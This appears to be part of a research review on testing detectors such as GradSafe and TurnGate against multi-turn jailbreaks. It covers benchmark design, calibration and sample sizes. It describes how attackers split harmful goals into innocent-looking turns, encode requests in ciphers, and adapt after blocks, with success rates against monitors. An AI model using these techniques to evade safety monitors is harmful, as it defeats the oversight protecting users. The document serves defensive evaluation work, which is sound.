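Testers should first score single prompts with the same model, reference direction, safety-critical parameters and text format that they will use for conversations. XSTest and ToxicChat are suitable because earlier results on both are available for comparison. If ROC-AUC on XSTest is close to 0.5, the detector does not work on that model, and its failure on conversations cannot be attributed to the number of turns. Sheta and colleagues did not report this check for Qwen2.5.

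A fair test needs more than one reference direction, because GradSafe's accuracy depends partly on the unsafe prompts used to build it. Repeating the comparison with perhaps ten directions, each built from different prompts, would show whether the drop in accuracy on conversations is larger than the variation between directions.

### One goal in five forms

The main comparison presents every harmful goal in five ways. The table uses the earlier example of a student who gets a tutoring assistant to write a forbidden essay.

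| Form | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| One prompt | A plain request to write the essay |
| Full conversation | Requests for themes, an outline, sample sentences and more sentences, then "Join these up and smooth the transitions", each as a separate turn |
| Last message alone | "Join these up and smooth the transitions" |
| Goal after filler | Harmless messages about the school timetable, as long as the student's earlier messages, then the plain request |
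| Merged | All the student's messages joined into one |

Husieva and Alvarez used similar arrangements to study hidden states. For a gradient-based detector, testers should put the benign conversations into the same five forms. Otherwise they might compare a single message from an attack with a whole benign conversation. They should also score each input once, without max pooling, and test windows separately.

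The invented ROC-AUC values below show how the forms help to locate a problem.

| Form | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Goal after filler | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Full conversation | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Last message alone | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Merged | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Both detectors work on single prompts and do much worse on conversations. Detector A's score drops by 0.20 when harmless messages surround an unchanged request, which suggests dilution, so shorter windows might help. Filler barely affects Detector B, but its score drops by another 0.28 when the attacker spreads the request over several messages. No choice of window is likely to fix that. Including the history raises either detector's score by only 0.02 over using the last message alone. Merging the turns lowers Detector A's score by a further 0.08, so its developers should keep the turns separate.

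Conversations merged into one prompt can read oddly, because later messages often refer to replies that are missing. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, avoided this by writing each attack as one prompt and then splitting it into several messages. They replaced the harmful words in a request with harmless ones and added instructions for decoding it. The text makes sense in both forms, and almost nothing changes except the structure. They also wrote 2,400 harmless prompts in the same format, half with ordinary words and half with alarming ones.

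Across eight models, the attacks succeeded about equally often as one prompt (21.0%) and over several turns (24.1%). But of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as one prompt. A detector can also have similar average scores on both forms while catching different goals in each, so testers should also count the goals it catches in one form and misses in the other. The attacks use ciphers, which few people write in, so a fair test also needs natural conversations.

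Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) offer more natural test material in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*. Their benchmark, HarmAmp, has 432 malicious and 446 benign scenarios. They tested models on each malicious goal in two forms, a single query and a conversation in which a simulated user pursued the goal step by step. The harm score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 10% with the single query to 86% with the conversation. This score measures the model's answers, but GradSafe relies on the same safety training, so it may well be weaker on the conversations. Sheta and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B in their main tests, so running GradSafe on both forms would be a natural next experiment.

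### Checking that the intent is spread out

A long conversation can still contain one message that reveals its purpose. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that, on average, the last half or so of an automated attack's messages achieved as much as the whole attack. Choosing complex goals does not prevent this. Guo and colleagues kept only goals that break down into at least three stages, yet in their printed example the user asks how a fake persona could gradually introduce a teenager to substance use. A detector could flag that message without seeing the earlier ones.

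One group of judges should read each user message alone, without knowing the goal or seeing the rest of the conversation. Mixing in messages from benign conversations would keep them from assuming that every message is part of an attack. A second group should read the complete conversations. An attack's intent is spread across messages if no judge in the first group flags any of them but the second group recognises the harm.

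A classifier could rate single messages in place of the judges, but it should not be the detector under test or one closely related to it. If GradSafe were used to select attacks in which no message scored above a given threshold, it would miss all of them when run on one message at a time with the same threshold.

Testers should apply the same filter to the benign conversations. If they filtered only the attacks, some benign conversations would still contain alarming messages, and a detector that responds to alarming words would rank the attacks below them. The filter also favours short conversations. If judges wrongly flag 5% of harmless-looking messages, 86% of three-message conversations pass but only 60% of ten-message ones. Testers should therefore match the lengths of the attacks and the benign conversations after filtering.

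Ordinary users also spread their requests over several messages. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) found that no single user message contained most of the conversation's distinct content words in 30.1% of the commercial conversations it studied and 48.7% of those from the PRISM collection. The benign set should include such conversations, because otherwise a detector could do well by flagging any request spread over several messages.

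Attacks that fail the filter are still useful as a comparison group, so testers should score them separately instead of discarding them.

### Matching the benign conversations

Each attack family needs its own benign set, matched in topic, number of user messages and message length. The WildChat sample that Sheta and colleagues matched to MHJ was much longer than their Crescendo attacks.

If a language model writes the attacks and people write the benign conversations, a detector may separate them by style. Testers can control for this by having the attacking model pursue harmless goals as well. If Crescendo attacks ranked below WildChat conversations but level with benign conversations by the same model, the model's polished style would explain much of the low ranking. Testers still need real conversations to estimate how often a service would interrupt its users.

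### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a detector's score can be inflated when calibration and test data come from the same sources. Fomin trained activation probes on 18 datasets with about 105,000 inputs, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, hidden instructions in documents, and benign text. In ordinary cross-validation, which holds out random inputs, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had a ROC-AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.912. For the smallest Qwen model, it fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

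A simple classifier could identify which dataset an input came from with 89% accuracy, using Llama's hidden states. Six of the datasets contained only malicious inputs and five only benign ones, so recognising the source was often enough to give the right answer. But the drop also appeared in datasets that mixed the two, so single-class datasets do not explain all of it. A test in which every attack comes from MHJ and every benign conversation from WildChat would also let a detector succeed by recognising the source.

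The same threshold also gave different results across unfamiliar datasets. The probe flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the Enron emails. It caught 91% of the attacks in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench.

Fomin did not test gradient-based detectors, and the basic GradSafe learns much less from data than a trained probe. But GradSafe's developers still choose the reference prompts, the window size and the threshold. When they test on one attack family or benign source, they should make these choices using only the others. They should also keep all versions of a goal on the same side of the split between tuning and test data. Holding out a dataset helps little if another dataset used the same method, so a second set of Crescendo attacks would not count as a new family.

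### Fixing the threshold beforehand

Testers should choose and record the threshold before they score any test conversations. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem give a rule for choosing it that has a statistical guarantee. The developer decides what share of attacks the detector must stop in time, say 90%, and collects calibration attacks, each labeled with its last acceptable turn. The rule selects the least strict threshold that stops slightly more than that share of them in time. With 99 calibration attacks, the detector must stop at least 90 in time.

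The detector then has at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack in time. Like the false-alarm guarantee described earlier, this is an average over calibration samples and does not cover unfamiliar attack methods. A threshold that blocks everyone also satisfies it. The guarantee is therefore useful only alongside a false positive rate and results on held-out attack families.

### Which replies the detector reads

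Testers should state whether the detector reads only the user's messages, or also the model's earlier replies, or also the reply the model is about to send. The 2026 review *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* similarly recommends that developers report what a monitor observes and the earliest point at which the harmful objective can be identified.

GradSafe could take the model's earlier replies as input, but not its next reply, because GradSafe uses "Sure" in place of that reply. Testers who want replies for MHJ have to generate them and should name the model they used.

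### Counting only timely detections

Testers should replay each conversation turn by turn, note when the detector first flags it, and count a detection only if it comes before the harmful reply reaches the user. To do this, they need to know which reply was harmful.

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) created a dataset, MTID, to train and test their detector, TurnGate. In MTID, the label t* marks the first turn at which sending the model's reply would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal. TurnGate is a four-billion-parameter language model that reads the whole conversation, including the reply about to be sent, and passes or blocks that reply.

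A block at t* is timely, a block before t* is early, and anything later is a miss. One of the scores gives early blocks partial credit, equal to the block's turn number divided by t*. If t* is 4, a block at turn 4 scores 1, one at turn 2 scores 0.5, and one at turn 5 scores 0.

Shen and colleagues generated the attacks with an automated agent that breaks a goal into innocent-looking questions and tries another route when the model refuses. After each reply, an automatic judge decided whether the attacker had enough information. The same agent also pursued harmless goals that share vocabulary with the harmful ones, which produced benign conversations that look suspicious, such as an academic discussion of the sociology of drug trafficking that includes blind spots in border enforcement. The published dataset covers chemistry and cybersecurity, with 400 harmful and 400 benign goals and 20 conversations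 for each.

On goals held out from training, TurnGate blocked 82.3% of attacks in time (41.4% at exactly t* and 40.9% earlier) and missed 17.7%. It also blocked 16.6% of the benign conversations, so some of the early blocks may have been false alarms that happened to occur in an attack. Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.2% of the benign conversations, but it missed 99.8% of the attacks.

Shen and colleagues argue that a detector needs to read the reply because the same question can lead to a vague answer or a dangerous one. The argument is sound, but their main comparison does not measure how much the replies helped. The comparison includes no version of TurnGate trained on user messages alone, and the untrained monitors that read replies missed more attacks than some that did not.

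A fair test should hold out topics as well as attack methods. When Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of attacks, compared with 20.8% when they trained it on cybersecurity.

MTID would suit a test of GradSafe, with some adjustments. Its attacks still need the check that harmful intent is spread across turns, since in one printed example the last user message openly asks about building a phishing website. The dataset also keeps only the sequence of messages that led to a successful attack. A real service would also have received the failed messages, which might have been easier to flag.

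Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem set the deadline for detection at the first malicious prompt. That label works only when some message is clearly malicious. If the intent is spread across the conversation so that no message is clearly malicious, t* is the better label. GradSafe would then have to flag the conversation no later than the user message at turn t*.

Fixed conversations cannot show how well a detector stops an attacker who reacts to it. Shen and colleagues also let their attacking agent change its approach whenever TurnGate blocked a reply. The agent's success rate was 26% with one round of attempts and almost 68% with five. Results from a fixed dataset are therefore likely to overstate how well a detector protects against persistent attackers.

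### What MultiBreak can supply

Most sets of multi-turn attacks are too small to divide by length, topic and tactic. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 attacks with 2,665 distinct harmful goals, compared with 406 goals in MHJ. The attacks are spread fairly evenly across lengths of two to six turns, so testers could measure a detector's accuracy at each length without relying on a handful of examples.

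Song and colleagues trained language models to write the attacks and kept those that succeeded against several target models and stayed close to the original goal. They fixed the user messages in advance, so every model receives the same ones. This makes comparisons between models cleaner than with Crescendo, whose messages depend on the target's replies. But a fixed script cannot adapt as a real attacker would.

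MultiBreak is a collection of attacks, so testers need to find matching benign conversations elsewhere. To build it, Song and colleagues started from five existing multi-turn datasets, including MHJ, so anyone who calibrates on MHJ should remove the overlap before testing on MultiBreak.

The collection has no ready-made pairs for the five forms either. Song and colleagues compared single prompts with conversations on the same goals, but a different attack generator wrote the single prompts, and that generator's style could explain part of the difference. Testers would do better to take the goals from MultiBreak and write the plain requests themselves.

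Whether an attack counts as successful can depend heavily on the judge. For a small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard labeled 83% of MultiBreak attacks successful, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled 27% successful. When people checked a sample, they agreed with Llama Guard's labels 77% of the time, but Llama Guard had labeled 60% of the harmless replies harmful. A test restricted to successful attacks therefore needs people to confirm at least some of the labels.

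### How many conversations are enough

If a detector flags none of n independent benign conversations, the highest false positive rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Sheta and colleagues had 183 synthetic benign conversations. Even if the detector had flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could have been as high as 1.6%. If it had flagged none of their 2,000 WildChat conversations, the rate could still have been as high as 0.15%. To show a rate below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 conversations with no false positives, and more if they find any.

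| False positives found | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1% | Conversations needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good detector can easily fail by bad luck. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a false positive. In 20,000 conversations it would produce about ten, which is few enough to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

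The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but MTID has 20 conversations for each goal, and these resemble one another. The test portion of MTID has about 60 benign goals, or 1,200 conversations. If a detector gave the same verdict on every conversation for a goal, those 1,200 conversations would count as only 60 independent observations. Even with no false positives in the test, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 4.9%. Testers should therefore resample whole goals instead of single conversations when they calculate confidence intervals.

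Estimating the true positive rate (TPR) takes fewer attack examples because the estimate does not have to be as precise. With about 400 independent attacks, a TPR near 50% has a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way, and with 100 the margin is 10 points. Each attack family and each important subgroup needs its own sample of this size.

Using the same goals in every form makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a detector catches 140 of 200 goals as single prompts and 110 of 200 as conversations, a difference of 15 percentage points. If the two counts came from separate sets of goals, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 24 points. If both counts came from the same 200 goals, with 40 caught only as single prompts and 10 only as conversations, the interval would run from about 8 to 22 points.

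### What to report

| Subject | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Detector | Model, reference prompts, number of reference directions tried, text format and window rule |
| Single prompts | ROC-AUC, TPR and FPR on XSTest and ToxicChat with the same settings |
| Five forms | Results for each form against benign inputs in that form, and the number of goals caught in only one of two forms |
| Spread of intent | Who judged the single messages, and separate results for attacks with and without a revealing message |
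| Attacks | Method, writer, target model, judge of success, and the number of failed or crashed runs |
| Benign conversations | Source, writer, matching by length and topic, label checks, and FPR per conversation for each source and length |
| Held-out data | Attack families, benign sources and topics that played no part in calibration |
| Threshold | Its value, the data and rule behind it, and confirmation that testers fixed it before the test |
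| Replies | Which replies the detector read, and which model wrote them |
| Timing | Shares of attacks flagged before the harmful reply, flagged only afterwards, and never flagged |
| Sample size | Numbers of goals and conversations, with intervals that treat each goal as one unit |
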